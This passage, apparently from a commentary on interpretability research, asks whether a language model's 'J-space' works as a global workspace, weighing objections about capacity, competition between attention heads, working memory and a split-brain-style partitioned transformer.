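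This is good evidence that two readings of the same word exclude each other. It is weaker evidence of competition for a workspace, because the activation outside the J-space also becomes sharply divided. Networks with thresholds may turn graded inputs into definite outputs for many reasons, and only some of these involve limited capacity. The experiment also doesn't test whether a single content switches on suddenly as its evidence grows. Dehaene and Naccache suggest testing this by showing the same picture at many levels of contrast to a model that can process images.

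They nevertheless take the ambiguity and dual-task results, which Gurnee and colleagues added after seeing a draft of the commentary, as signs that the system has limited capacity. They leave open whether its limits resemble human ones.

### A single state of mind?

Twenty-five active concepts would be a lot for a workspace, since Dehaene and Naccache put human working memory at three or four items. They argue that the J-lens inflates the number by splitting one idea into several words. The concepts might be facets of one object or scene, and best understood as a single "state of mind", or what Baars called a context.

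If they are right, the J-space at one position makes one broadcast with many parts, and most of the apparent conflict between one broadcast and many disappears. Heads that write "whale", "ocean" and "swimming" would all contribute to the same content.

Any collection of contents can be called one state, so the claim needs a test. We can ask whether the parts come and go together. The animal words appear as a group after the first few animals and leave as a group when colours arrive. Among the unrelated words, older ones drop out as the model reads new ones, so they are better described as a few separate items than as one scene. Dehaene and Naccache accept something close to this when they add that the J-space holds "a small number of coherent ideas".

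Butlin and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that 25 may understate the real capacity because the lens misses concepts that have no single-token name. They also distinguish a *stream* of representations, in which common mechanisms govern what gets in and what effects it has, from a set of representations that are all accessible. A creative-writing concept and an arithmetic concept could both be reportable and widely used even if they reached other components by unrelated routes and had little influence on each other. By that standard, a limited number of active vectors is some evidence that the contents form one thing, but shared mechanisms would be better evidence.

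### Limited capacity without competing heads

Even a firm limit on the J-space would not show that heads compete to fill it. The layer adds every head's output to the vector, so any selection among those outputs has to happen later.

Competition could come from several other parts of the model. Source positions compete within a single head because its attention weights sum to 1, so more weight on one word leaves less for the others. MLP neurons with thresholds could strengthen the leading content and drop the weaker one, and the shared rescaling makes everything else fainter when one content grows. In the ambiguity experiment, the competing contents enter together in the input vector, before any head has run.

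We don't know which of these matters for the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues found that the same information can be inside or outside the J-space, depending on what the task requires. This suggests some form of selection, but they have not identified the mechanism. Butlin and colleagues say that explaining the mechanism might change the current understanding of limited capacity.

This gap gives some support to izaktait's objection that a workspace must select one packet at a time from competing sub-units and broadcast it back to them. He thinks the J-space is better described as working memory, which keeps information stable while the layers process it.

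His point about selection is stronger than his point about the content's return. Gurnee and colleagues reply to objections about recurrence that a network with enough layers can do what a recurrent one does, for as many steps as it has layers. A later layer can then do what an earlier one would do if it ran again. But the same head never gets its own content back within a pass, even when it works on later positions, because it reads each earlier vector as it was before the head's layer wrote to it. The content can return to the head only if the model puts it into a word and reads that word as new input, and a word carries far less information than a vector.

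But adding doesn't become selecting however many layers the model has, so the vector that the heads write to isn't a workspace in his sense. The J-space might still be one if later processing does the selecting, but then the contents compete rather than the heads, and a content may come from one head, several heads or none.

Calling the J-space working memory would also change how we interpret the capacity experiments, because a memory can hold several items without making several broadcasts. Six list words would then be six stored items, and we would still have to find out which components could use each of them.

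### Two J-spaces in one model

Dehaene and Naccache note that Claude has no hemispheres, but they wonder whether a suitably partitioned model could have two J-spaces that sometimes disagree, like the hemispheres of a split-brain patient. In these patients, surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain.

Philosophers disagree about how to count streams of consciousness in split-brain patients. *Phenomenal disunities in the split brain* describes a view, which Bayne and Chalmers among others have defended, that a patient's experience stays unified although access to its contents does not. According to Closer To Truth's *Bayne's Unified Multidimensional Consciousness*, Bayne holds that conscious perception switches back and forth between the hemispheres, so there are never two streams at once.

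Broadcasts would be easier to count in a partitioned transformer, because we would only need to know which parts have access to what, and we could read both halves directly. We could divide GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions into two blocks of 384. In each layer, six heads and half of the MLP neurons would read from and write to only the left block, and the rest only the right. Each block would have its own normalisation, so that large values in one could not shrink the values in the other, and the two would be combined only in the final prediction. The left block might then hold "spider" while the right holds "ant".

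There is still one vector per position, so counting by medium gives one broadcast, which is plainly wrong here. The other criteria give two, because the contents can vary separately and no component before the final prediction can read both. Neither content can displace the other, because they don't share any space. Increasing the number of heads in each block from six to sixty would not change these counts.

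If a few heads in the later layers read from both blocks, "spider" and "ant" would share some readers while keeping most of their own, as in partial unity. Each added connection would make the model a little less like two broadcasting systems, but there is no particular connection at which the two become one.
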